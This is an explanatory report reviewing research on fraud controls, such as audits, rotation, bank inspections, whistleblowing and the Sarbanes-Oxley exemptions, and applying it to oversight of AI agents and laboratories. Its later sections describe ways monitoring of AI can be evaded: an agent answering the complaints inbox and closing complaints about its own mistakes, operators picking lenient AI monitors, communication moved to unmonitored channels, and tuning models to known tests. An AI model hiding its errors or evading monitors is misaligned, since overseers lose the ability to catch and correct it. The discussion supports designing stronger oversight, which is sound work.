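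The group with fewer than 100 employees includes firms of five people as well as firms of 95, so the smallest may have even fewer controls. The group's median loss was $126,000, the highest of the four size groups, though the lowest was $100,000. A loss of that size is also a larger share of a small organisation's revenue.

### Why the raw comparisons can mislead

The survey covers only discovered frauds, which can make a control look better than it is. For example, two groups of companies might each suffer the same nine frauds, costing $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $75,000, $150,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $900,000. The first group does surprise audits and finds all nine. The second does none and finds only the five largest. The median known loss is $75,000 in the first group and $200,000 in the second, so surprise audits appear to cut losses by 63%, although both groups lost the same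 amount.

Deterrence can have the opposite effect. If the audits had deterred the people behind the five smallest frauds, the first group would have suffered only the other four, with a median loss of $300,000. The audits would then look harmful even though they had prevented five frauds. An organisation that deterred all fraud wouldn't appear in the survey. Measuring deterrence requires a different kind of study, such as a field experiment that varies the chance of inspection.

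Organizations that have one control also tend to have others. Victims with a code of conduct had a 50% lower median loss than those without one, the same difference as for surprise audits. A code of conduct is unlikely to work as well as surprise audits, and the 12% of victims without a code probably lacked many other controls too.

Organisation size could also distort the comparisons, since larger organisations have more controls, but ACFE's figures limit how much size can explain. Across the four size groups, the median loss ranges only from $100,000 to $126,000. If management review made no difference within any group, the medians with and without it would both fall within that range and differ by at most 21%, but they actually differ by 55%.

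Grouping the victims by revenue gives a range of $100,000 to $145,000, a maximum gap of 31%. So size alone can't account for the differences for management review, data monitoring, surprise audits or job rotation. It could account for most of the 33% difference for hotlines and external audits, but only if the organisations without these controls had the highest revenue, which seems unlikely.

The perpetrator's rank is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Median losses range from $50,000 for frauds by employees to $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives, so a difference in who committed the frauds could produce a gap of up to 89%. If owners or executives often commit the fraud in organisations without management review, that could explain the entire 55% difference in losses.

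The figures also change a lot between editions. Job rotation was associated with a 23% lower median loss in ACFE's 2024 edition and a 49% lower one in the 2026 edition. Meanwhile, the difference for external audits fell from 52% to 33%, and for hotlines from 50% to 33%. The controls are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

With a hotline, the median loss was $100,000 in both editions of the ACFE survey. Without one, it fell from $200,000 to $150,000, which accounts for all of the narrowing between the two groups. Part of the reason may be that examiners tend to report round numbers, which makes medians jump. ACFE gives no margins of error for these comparisons.

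In *The Most Effective Controls in Limiting Fraud Losses*, John Warren, then ACFE's general counsel, reported that hotlines ranked first across the 2008, 2010 and 2012 editions combined, with a 54.5% lower median loss. He described the method as giving "a general indication" of the controls' impact. In 2026, nine controls had larger differences in median loss than hotlines.

The difference in median loss associated with data monitoring has been steadier. It was 60% in the edition covered by FM magazine's *Biennial report details fraud's impact worldwide*, 54% in the 2016 edition according to Journal of Accountancy's *Anti-fraud controls cut into losses*, 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2026. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a bias that affects every edition would also give steady results.

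The sample may also be unrepresentative, because examiners chose whether to respond and fewer than a quarter of the responses were usable. ACFE acknowledged in 2024 that some findings probably reflect which organisations hire certified examiners. A shop owner who quietly dismisses a dishonest bookkeeper, for example, is unlikely to hire an examiner, so the survey would probably miss that case.

Asking each examiner for their largest case adds a further distortion, because the largest of 20 frauds will usually be bigger than the largest of three. In the 2026 survey, 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years, while 41% had investigated five or fewer. If busy examiners tend to work for organisations with many controls, their larger cases would make the controls look less useful than they are.

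### Regressions on fraud-case data

Researchers have run several regressions on ACFE's data to estimate how much one factor matters while holding others constant, and some of the patterns in the raw medians disappear.

*Thieves from within* (Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue, 2012) used a 2006 survey of Canadian cases. The perpetrator's position, gender and education and the presence of accomplices each seemed to affect losses when examined separately, but only position and collusion remained statistically significant when all the factors were examined together. In the raw figures for 2026, perpetrators with a postgraduate degree still caused a median loss of $234,000, compared with $55,000 for those who left education after high school or earlier. Much of that gap may exist because people with degrees get more senior jobs.

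ACFE reports that fraud is more costly the longer the perpetrator has worked for the organisation, with median losses rising from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after ten years. But Timofeyev (2015), in *Analysis of predictors of organizational losses due to occupational corruption*, found that length of service did not predict losses in 1,694 corruption cases from 37 countries. Higher losses were predicted by positions that gave the perpetrator an information advantage and by higher revenue at the victim organisation. Corruption is only one kind of fraud, so both findings could be right.

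The most useful regression for compensating controls is in *Cutting fraud losses in Canadian organizations* (Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue, 2015), which covers six controls: hotlines, regular ethics or fraud training, surprise audits, internal audits, external audits and background checks. Each of the first four was associated with lower losses when analyzed separately. When the analysis allowed for the overlap among all six, only hotlines and surprise audits remained significant. The median loss was 54% lower with hotlines and 69% lower with surprise audits.

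This is better evidence for surprise audits than ACFE's raw comparison because it accounts for organisations using several controls together, at least for these six controls. Internal audits may still have a real effect. If most organisations with internal audits also have hotlines, it is hard to separate the two effects in a regression, and a real effect can lose its statistical significance. The study did not include management review, data monitoring or job rotation, so it is not evidence for or against them.

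Other researchers have considered controls alongside characteristics of the organisation and the perpetrator. In *When Do Victims of Non-Financial Fraud Lose More?*, Timofeev (2016; also spelled Timofeyev) summarised work with Eberhard Feess that combined overlapping controls into a few composite measures. Every composite, whether of internal or external controls, was associated with significantly lower losses. This result supports having controls in general, but it can't isolate the effect of any one control.

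Feess and Timofeyev (2020), in *Behavioral Red Flags and Loss Sizes from Asset Misappropriation*, examined thefts from US organisations. They found that losses were higher when the perpetrator was in financial distress or had a "wheeler-dealer" attitude, even after adjusting for the organisation's anti-fraud controls and other factors. Kalovya (2020), in *Determinants of occupational fraud losses*, analysed 109 survey responses from Tanzania and also found that losses depend on the offender, the organisation and the situation.

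Surprise audits and hotlines are therefore the two individual controls that still have support after adjustment for other controls. Adjusting for size would probably not remove the benefit of surprise audits, because median losses vary little with size in ACFE's figures. But these regressions, too, include only discovered frauds, and adjustment cannot account for the frauds that nobody found.

### The 5% of revenue estimate

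One of ACFE's headline figures, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, is an estimate by the examiners who answered its survey. ACFE did not calculate it from the 2,402 cases. It applies the 5% to the world's annual output to get a total of more than $5.5 trillion.

Losses vary too much between cases for one percentage to describe them well. Peltier-Rivest (2009), in *An analysis of the victims of occupational fraud*, compared losses in the 2006 Canadian survey with the victims' annual sales and found a median loss of 0.3% of sales and a mean of 9%. These figures cover single cases at organisations known to be victims, so they neither confirm nor refute an estimate of all fraud in a year. An AI operator should not use the 5% estimate to decide how much to spend on monitoring.

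### How far this carries over to AI

ACFE's cases all involve people who deliberately enriched themselves, so the findings apply most directly when a person uses an AI system to do the same, for example by having a payment agent send money to a fake supplier. Management review and surprise audits should then be about as useful as they are against a dishonest bookkeeper, if the reviewer can get records the operator has not edited.

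Audits timed to catch human fraud would be too slow for AI agents, which act much faster than people. A surprise audit twice a year might catch a bookkeeper's small thefts fairly early, but it would examine an agent's payments long after the money had gone.

The survey has no data on honest error, and some controls would probably rank differently if judged on how well they catch it. Surprise inspections help because a dishonest person can prepare for an announced one. An operator who has unknowingly misconfigured an agent has nothing to hide, so checking a random sample on an announced date should work just as well. Tips might still help, since a customer who receives the wrong refund can complain whether or not the error was deliberate.

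Tips from outsiders may matter most to someone who runs an agent alone and has no colleagues to notice a problem. Outsiders supplied 34% of the tips in ACFE's survey, which works out at roughly 15% of all the frauds, slightly more than management review found. The people whom an agent emails or pays could play the same part, but they need a way to reach somebody other than the operator. If the agent answers the complaints inbox, it could close a complaint about its own mistake before any person reads it. (Company records are a better source on how well internal reporting channels work.)

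At an AI laboratory, a bigger worry than theft is that executives will present weak test results as good ones. The nearest category in ACFE's survey is financial statement fraud, the deliberate misstatement of an organisation's results. It made up only 6% of the cases, and the median amount misstated, as opposed to stolen, was $1,000,000. These frauds lasted a median of 24 months, twice as long as fraud in general, which gives some reason to expect that deliberate misreporting of test results could also stay hidden for a long time. But a laboratory can also overstate a model's safety through wishful thinking, and ACFE's cases don't show how often that happens.

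Surveys of fraud cases don't show how an AI model would respond to these controls. People may steal less when they expect an inspection because they fear losing their jobs or going to prison. A model has no job to lose, so any deterrent effect reflected in the figures for surprise audits might not apply to it. An unannounced check of its logs could still reveal what it did.

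## Field experiments and natural experiments on inspection

Researchers can avoid the main weaknesses of fraud surveys by studying a change in inspection. In a field experiment, they randomly choose who faces a new check and measure misconduct in both groups, whether or not anyone has caught it. In a natural experiment, an existing rule or timetable determines who faces the check, and the researchers have to show that this had nothing to do with how honest people were.

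### Announced audits of village roads

In late 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to surface a dirt road under a national programme financed by the World Bank. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. In each village, an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and wrote the accounts. The state audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects.

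In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly chose districts containing 283 of the villages for guaranteed audits. Before construction began, these villages learned that the agency would audit them and read out its findings at a public village meeting.

The researchers could not measure the missing money from the accounts alone, because the village teams had written them. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The researchers also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They then calculated the missing money as the difference between the estimated cost and the cost in the village's accounts. Some sand blows away even on an honest job, so Olken built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

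In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing. In villages that expected an audit with certainty, 19.2% was missing, a fall of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. Including extras such as culverts and retaining walls, the fall was slightly larger, at 9.1 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because one analysis found a fall of only 4.8 points in missing road spending, which could be due to chance. The percentages missing in each group also depend on how well the test roads captured normal losses.

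The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their only audit.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. A simple model of deterrence helps explain this. In the model, an official steals when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance of an audit times the chance that the audit proves the theft. Suppose an official can skim $500 and an audit would prove it one time in ten. To deter him, the penalty would have to exceed $125,000 if the chance of an audit were 4%, or $5,000 if an audit were certain.

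In Java, the auditors found some problem in 90% of the villages, but it was usually procedural, such as missing receipts. They rarely found proof of misused funds, penalties were mild, and few village officials were prosecuted. Missing spending fell furthest, to about 6%, in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the road team had to account for the money. Others received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by at most about three percentage points in either group, and chance could explain that drop.

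The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but not theft of materials. Workers had a reason to check their own pay, whereas nobody in particular lost out when the road had too little gravel. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed all of them, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

The people an AI agent deals with may behave like those workers. A customer will complain about a refund that is too small but has little reason to report one that is too large. Complaints can therefore compensate for a missing overseer only where an error hurts somebody likely to notice it.

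### Who picks and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories have to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Under the rules, auditors need a certificate, can lose it for filing false reports, and may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Before the reform described here, the fee averaged about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

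Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new auditing system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so plants could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the measurements regardless of the results. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

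The colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter such as soot), but only 41% met it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

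The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. That figure drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap a few extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

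The experiment can't show which part of the reform did the work, because every plant under the new system got all of it. There were too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another:

- If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and repeat readings would do little to change that.
- If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor on a generous fixed fee could take a bribe as well.
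- If the fixed fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford to take the measurements.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors who had recently faced repeat readings at plants under the old system also became more accurate there, which suggests that rechecking had an effect of its own. Both findings come from outside the randomised comparison and are weaker evidence, because something else could have changed at the same time.

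The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, so the plants had separated the work from the checking by the usual definition, but this achieved little while the plants controlled the auditors' income. An AI laboratory that hires an outside evaluator, negotiates the fee and can choose someone else next time is in the same position as the plants were then. For that reason, some proposals for auditing AI companies would change who pays the auditor. Repeat readings are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. A laboratory could let an outsider choose a random fifth of its reported test results and rerun those tests, though the outsider would need access to the same version of the model.

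### A loan officer who expects a successor

Small organisations may be unable to pay for outside auditors, but some could tell an employee that a colleague will take over the work. ACFE's surveys associate job rotation with smaller losses but do not show that rotation caused the difference. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) comes closer to showing cause, using the internal records of a multinational bank in Argentina, which covered 100 loan officers and 1,248 corporate borrowers.

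Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated the firm's risk every month, so a bad rating cast doubt on the officer's own earlier advice. The bank recommended that no officer stay with the same client for more than three years. A relationship that had lasted nearly that long had a 58% chance of ending within three months. The rule works as a natural experiment because the end date depended on when the officer had taken on the client, not on how the client was doing.

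If officers report honestly, firms with worse ratings should default more often. Hertzberg and colleagues tested this, controlling for the ratings other banks gave the same firm in the same month so that real changes in the firm's health would not distort the result. On a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, firms rated 2 at the end of an officer's second year with them were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the third year, with a handover approaching, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

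A second score, which a computer calculated from verifiable data such as accounts and repayment history, showed no such pattern. This suggests that the officers were collecting the same information throughout but had been holding it back. The prospect of a successor was enough to improve their ratings, even when the officer ended up keeping the client.

The officers' careers explain why they held back bad news. Those who downgraded a client in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors' careers did not suffer when they reported bad news in their first six months. An approaching handover did not change the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

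The study covers one bank and only relationships that lasted at least 33 months. It cannot show how officers would have behaved without rotation, or whether two years would work better than three. A shorter cycle has drawbacks, because an officer who leaves takes away knowledge of the client that is hard to write down.

Rotation can even worsen performance. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which managers can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower. When the information is soft and a loan goes bad around a handover, managers can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame, so both have less reason to work hard on the loan.

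The same condition applies to handing over an AI agent. If one employee runs the agent for six months and a colleague then takes over, the colleague can report earlier mistakes without embarrassment. But if the logs are incomplete, or the first employee could edit them, the two can blame each other for whatever the agent did. Someone who works alone has no colleague to hand over to, but a client or an outside bookkeeper could take over the records for a week.

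### Unannounced inspections of Italian banks

Banks in Italy report their own bad loans to the Bank of Italy, the national supervisor. Admitting a bad loan reduces a bank's capital, so a weak bank has a reason to keep lending to a failing firm and call the loan healthy. The supervisor sends inspectors to some banks each year to check their reports. At mutual banks, which are small local lenders, a typical team has five people and stays for about two months. The inspectors can read loan applications and internal emails that are not in the bank's regular reports, and they can order the bank to reclassify a loan. The bank does not know beforehand whether or when they will come.

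Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. Each year about 143 were eligible for inspection, and inspectors visited roughly 77. The others were not inspected, largely because the supervisor had too few inspectors in their area. After an inspection, a bank's recorded bad loans rose by about 3.6% compared with those of eligible banks that were not inspected, and the money it set aside for loan losses rose by 3.8%. Both increases came within the first quarter after the inspection.

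The inspected banks' total lending also fell by about 2.3% before recovering after seven quarters. The entire cut was in lending to failing firms. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff for internal control.

The supervisor ranks eligible banks for inspection with a confidential formula rather than choosing them at random, and the researchers could see the ranking only for the banks on the final list. Each year the supervisor also added about seven banks on its own judgement, for instance after a tip from a whistleblower. Recorded bad loans at the two groups of banks followed similar paths before the inspections, which supports the study's comparison. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* examined two surprise inspection programmes in Portugal and also found that inspected banks became less willing to refinance failing firms.

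The rise in recorded bad loans is mainly evidence that inspectors detect misreporting. They can force a bank to correct its books, so the 3.6% may be just what they found. The rise doesn't show that banks report more honestly between visits because they fear the next one. For an AI laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be an outsider who arrives without notice, reads the raw test results and internal messages, and can make the company correct its published figures.

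### Software that checks every sale

Software can check every transaction, while inspectors visit only rarely. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that installed a program to find signs of theft in sales records. For example, a waiter might take cash for a meal and then cancel the bill. Because the restaurants installed the program at different times, the researchers could compare the change at restaurants that had just installed it with the change over the same period at restaurants that had not.

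Theft fell and productivity rose. WashU's *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud* reports that revenue rose by about 7%. These improvements came mainly from staff changing their behavior, and much less from restaurants replacing dishonest staff.

Revenue also rises when waiters sell more, so the 7% does not measure theft. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed at a restaurant when the program arrived. If a company installed the program and sent in a stricter manager at the same time, the comparison would count the manager's effect as the program's. The program would also miss any theft that leaves no trace in the sales records.

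Bank supervisors have begun to use software in a similar way. The Central Bank of Brazil runs a program that leads to supervisory action when a bank's data needs attention. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) found that banks subject to this action revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to firms with poor credit. The supervisor did not pick these banks at random, so some might have corrected their reports anyway.

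Of the checks described here, only the automated ones could keep pace with an AI agent. But in both of these cases, someone other than the party being checked ran the software, and an operator who controls her own agent's alerts lacks that protection.

### Misconduct that moves or comes back

The fall in missing road money in Java overstates how much honesty improved. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, close and distant relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials became 8 points more likely. These are large changes, since only about 30% of households overall had such work.

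An innocent explanation is that a project head who expects an audit may hire relatives because he trusts them to work properly. Olken found some evidence against this. People with many other social ties did not gain in the same way, and officials' relatives were more likely than similar villagers to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He considers the question open.

Misconduct can also return once the inspectors have gone. *Stressed Banks?* examined a large review that the European Central Bank announced in advance. After the announcement, banks sold some of their riskier securities, but they bought risky securities again once the review was over. At least some of the risk they shed had meanwhile moved to other financial firms. The banks did not go back to riskier lending after the review, perhaps because a loan is harder to sell and buy back than a security.

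The Argentine ratings followed a similar cycle. They became accurate as a handover approached and began to lose accuracy again after the three-year mark.

Both patterns could appear around an AI system. If an outside reviewer reads only the emails that an agent sends through the company's mail server, an operator with something to hide can have the agent use a messaging service instead. If a laboratory knows which tests its model will face before release, it can work on those and neglect whatever they don't cover. This is harder when the reviewer changes what they look at from one visit to the next, or can see every channel through which the system acts.

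### What the checked party could not control

In each of these cases the checked party knew something about the check but could not control all of it:

| Checked party | What it could expect | What was out of its hands |
|---|---|---|
| Village road teams, Olken | A certain audit | The choice of auditors and the amount of rock found in the road |
| Pollution auditors, Duflo and colleagues | A repeat of one reading in five | Which readings, which plant and who paid |
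| Loan officers, Hertzberg and colleagues | A possible handover after three years | What the successor would report |
| Mutual banks, Passalacqua and colleagues | Occasional inspections | Whether and when inspectors came, and which files they read |
| Restaurant staff, Pierce and colleagues | Routine checks of sales, if they knew about the program | The program's analysis of the sales records |

An announced check can therefore work well when the only practical way to pass it is to do the job properly and nobody can reverse the improvement afterwards. Otherwise the date should be a surprise. The Javanese villages knew that an audit was coming, but the obvious way to prepare was to put more rock in the road, which is what the government wanted. The European banks, however, could prepare by selling securities and reverse the sales later.

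Suppose an operator runs an AI agent that pays invoices. Announcing that an outside bookkeeper will compare every payment this quarter with the bank's statement would do little harm, because the operator cannot change the statement, and the announcement might make her more careful. Announcing a Friday inspection of the agent's permissions would be much less useful, because she could restrict them on Thursday and restore them on Monday.

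A check doesn't have to cover everything. If the colleges had chosen each reading to repeat independently, an auditor in Gujarat who invented ten readings would have had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated. The chance would be lower if the colleges repeated readings in batches, one plant at a time. An operator choosing how an outsider should sample an agent's work faces the same problem, since checking ten payments from one supplier reveals less about the whole than checking ten from different suppliers.

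Someone who both runs and oversees an agent can't surprise herself with an inspection, but she can ask someone else to choose the day and draw the sample from records she can't edit. This takes that person much less time than watching the agent would. For the inspection to deter her as well as help her, that person has to report to someone with power over her, such as her employer or client.

### When the checked party has nothing to lose

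Much of the improvement in these studies came from people who feared being caught. The road teams in Java put more into the roads before the final auditors arrived. The loan officers in Argentina became more candid while they still had their clients, and most of the improvement in the restaurants came from people who kept their jobs. An AI model has no wages, election or career at stake. Telling an agent that someone will audit its log might change what it does, because models respond to their instructions. But these studies give no reason to expect a large change, or even an improvement.

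Removing the penalty from the deterrence model leaves the chance of detection, which is the chance of an inspection times the chance that the inspection finds the problem. The chance of detection does not depend on what the checked party fears. A repeat reading exposes a false figure whether an auditor invented it or a faulty instrument produced it, and rerunning a sample of an AI agent's work likewise exposes false results whatever their cause.

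Once a problem is detected, it has to be corrected, and with an AI system a person usually has to do that. The restaurant program worked largely because waiters changed their own behaviour. An agent that keeps sending duplicate payments may carry on after an alert unless somebody changes its instructions, reduces its permissions or replaces the model. The Italian inspections are a closer parallel because the inspectors could order a correction. A monitoring arrangement for an agent should therefore specify who must act on an alert and how quickly, and let that person stop the agent without the operator's consent.

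Random assignment is also useful when the checker is a program. Suppose an operator tries five AI monitors on her agent and keeps the one that raises the fewest alerts. She may only want fewer interruptions, but she has selected for leniency, as the plants in Gujarat did. She cannot do this if an outsider assigns the monitor. The outsider still has to test the monitors first, because random assignment among five poor ones would not help.

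Rotation loses more of its effect when applied to AI models. Like the new loan officer, a second model that takes over an agent's task has no stake in defending the earlier work and may find mistakes in it. But the prospect of a successor will not make the first model more careful. And if the successor is a copy of the first, it has the same weaknesses.

Fear of the consequences still affects how the people around the system behave. An employee who configures an agent to pay a fake supplier can lose their job, and an executive who publishes misleading test results can lose their reputation. The evidence from Java, Gujarat and Argentina applies to these people fairly directly, although the penalties and the chance of proving misconduct will differ.

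Unpredictable sampling is also useful when it deters no one. A laboratory that adjusts a model until it passes a known set of tests may, even without intending to, produce a model that does well on those tests and badly on similar ones. An outside evaluator can check for this by keeping some test questions secret and comparing the model's results on them with its results on the published ones.

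## What company and bank records show

Field experiments are good at showing cause and effect, but each covers a single programme, bank or trade. Company filings, tax returns and complaint records cover thousands of organisations over many years. But nobody assigned their controls at random, so organisations with good controls may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Small companies that assess their own controls

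US securities law allows a rough comparison between self-review and outside review. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of every listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting each year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's external auditor to give an opinion on those controls as well. Smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt from section 404(b), so their auditors still examine the accounts but don't have to give an opinion on the controls.

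*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates how often managers at exempt companies call weak controls effective. According to a summary by the law blog freewritings.law (2018), about 9.3% of the exempt companies that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and the figure falls to 5.8% with an auditor's opinion. Auditors therefore seem to remove a little over a third of the misreporting.

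No auditor had tested the exempt companies' controls, so the researchers inferred which companies were misreporting and called the misreporting "suspected". If their method wrongly flags some companies with sound controls, both percentages are too high.

Many managers admit to weak controls. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, an average of about 5% of the largest companies reported ineffective controls, compared with 16% of mid-sized companies and 42% of the smallest, which are exempt from the auditor's opinion. Suppose that 9.3% of the remaining 58% of the smallest companies were wrong to call their controls effective. That would be about 5% of all the smallest companies, or one false claim for every eight admissions. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods.

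The larger companies' figures may make their controls look better than they were during the year, since a weakness that a company finds and fixes by year-end need not appear in the report. Where both managers and auditors gave a verdict, the SEC found only two disagreements across all the companies and years in its data. But managers and auditors tell each other about problems before they publish, so their verdicts are not independent. The same caution applies when an AI laboratory and its outside evaluator publish matching conclusions after discussing a draft.

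A shortage of trained staff explains many of the weaknesses. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* found that 23.7% of management reports for fiscal 2021 described ineffective controls, and 71.5% of those, or about one in six of all management reports, cited a lack of trained accounting staff. Among companies reporting for the first time, 55.2% had ineffective controls. These figures do not show how many companies had poor segregation of duties, since a company could have five bookkeepers to divide the work among but none who understands a complicated lease.

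### What the misreporting cost

Ge and colleagues estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared this saving with two costs of misreporting. Operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that did not fix their controls, and the market value of companies that hid weak controls took longer to fall. The researchers valued that delay at $935 million.

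The researchers estimated the fees by comparing small companies that needed the auditor's opinion with exempt ones, and found a difference of $73,165 a year. Multiplying this by the 5,302 exempt "firms" in the law blog's summary gives $388 million, so the 5,302 figure probably counts annual reports rather than separate companies. The researchers estimated the costs from the suspected misreporters' later earnings and share returns.

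The two costs should not simply be added together, because when a share price stays too high for a year, people who buy in that year lose money to the people who sell to them. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, though bad management could have caused both the weak controls and the poor performance.

The comparison also depends heavily on the price of an audit. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 in the year they lost it. At that price, the exemption would have saved Ge and colleagues' companies about $1.16 billion, well above the $719 million. GAO's companies were paying more recent prices and may have been larger, so the true saving was probably lower. But neither fee estimate includes the time a company's own staff spend helping the auditor.

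The SEC estimates that less than 6% of exempt companies chose to pay for an auditor's opinion on their controls in 2024. Most apparently thought it was not worth the money, but the SEC points out that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company. An AI laboratory has a similar incentive to buy too little outside evaluation, because it pays the whole bill while much of the benefit goes to users and the public.

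### Evidence that the auditor's opinion adds little

In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to more companies with annual revenue below $100 million, and many of them stopped obtaining the auditor's opinion. McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited (2024) compared these companies with others that still needed the opinion, in a working paper that the SEC describes. They found no significant difference in how often managers disclosed material weaknesses or in the quality of financial reporting. However, controls that an auditor has recently tested may take years to deteriorate, and the SEC expects any effect of an exemption to be gradual.

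Self-assessment may also improve controls by itself. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies with a market value below $150 million. Some were exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on their controls. After managers at these exempt companies first had to assess the controls themselves, the likelihood of material misstatements fell more than at small companies that also needed an auditor's opinion. Having to publish a verdict may have led managers to test controls they had taken for granted. The exempt companies may also have had more room to improve.

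Someone who runs an AI agent by herself could copy this with little effort. Once a quarter, she could write down which actions the agent may take, how she would detect a bad one, and when she last tested that check, then send the document to her client. This would probably expose forgotten permissions, but it would do little to stop her from lying.

Corrections to published accounts are less clear evidence. According to GAO, an average of 2.5% of exempt smaller companies issued material restatements each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed the auditor's opinion. The average for newly listed companies with an exemption was 4.0%. The smaller companies could still have made more errors than the mid-sized ones, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds a mistake, and fewer people check an exempt company's accounts.

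Auditors also miss many control weaknesses. GAO summarises a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. Only 34% had received an unfavourable opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

An auditor's unfavourable opinion on a company's internal controls can be a useful warning of fraud. CFO magazine reported on research by Donelson, Ege and McInnis, who collected about 14,000 such opinions and identified 127 cases of fraud. Auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of the frauds came to light. In three-quarters of those 36 cases, the fraud was already under way when the auditor did the work. The association between material weaknesses and fraud came entirely from weaknesses that created a general opportunity for fraud, such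 as company-wide incompetence in accounting. Giving one person control over an AI agent's permissions, payments and logs creates the same kind of opportunity.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting another 1,596 companies, about 58% of those that currently need the auditor's opinion. It argues partly that larger companies attract more analysts, journalists and professional investors, whose scrutiny may compensate for the loss of that opinion by disciplining managers. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, points out that the newly exempt companies would include GE Vernova, which has about 75,000 employees. Analysts can notice an odd profit margin, but they cannot test who can alter the ledger. Similarly, users of an AI model may discover that it behaves badly, but they cannot see how the laboratory tested it.

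### Companies with more internal complaints

Employees can compensate for a missing overseer by reporting what they see, and tips expose more of the frauds in ACFE's surveys than any other method. A year without complaints is not necessarily a good year. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) found that companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. According to the trade magazine Internal Auditor, these companies also received fewer and smaller government fines.

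The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and how often people report them. If a company has 50 problems and its staff report 80% of them, its managers receive 40 reports and can deal with most of the problems before somebody sues. If another company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, its managers receive only ten reports and don't know about the other 90 problems. Stubben and Welch therefore interpret a large number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

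Companies can also easily keep the number of reports low. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which supplied the data for the research, Stubben and Welch write that many executive teams told compliance officers they wanted zero reports. Managers can achieve this by not telling staff about the system or by making them uncomfortable about using it. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

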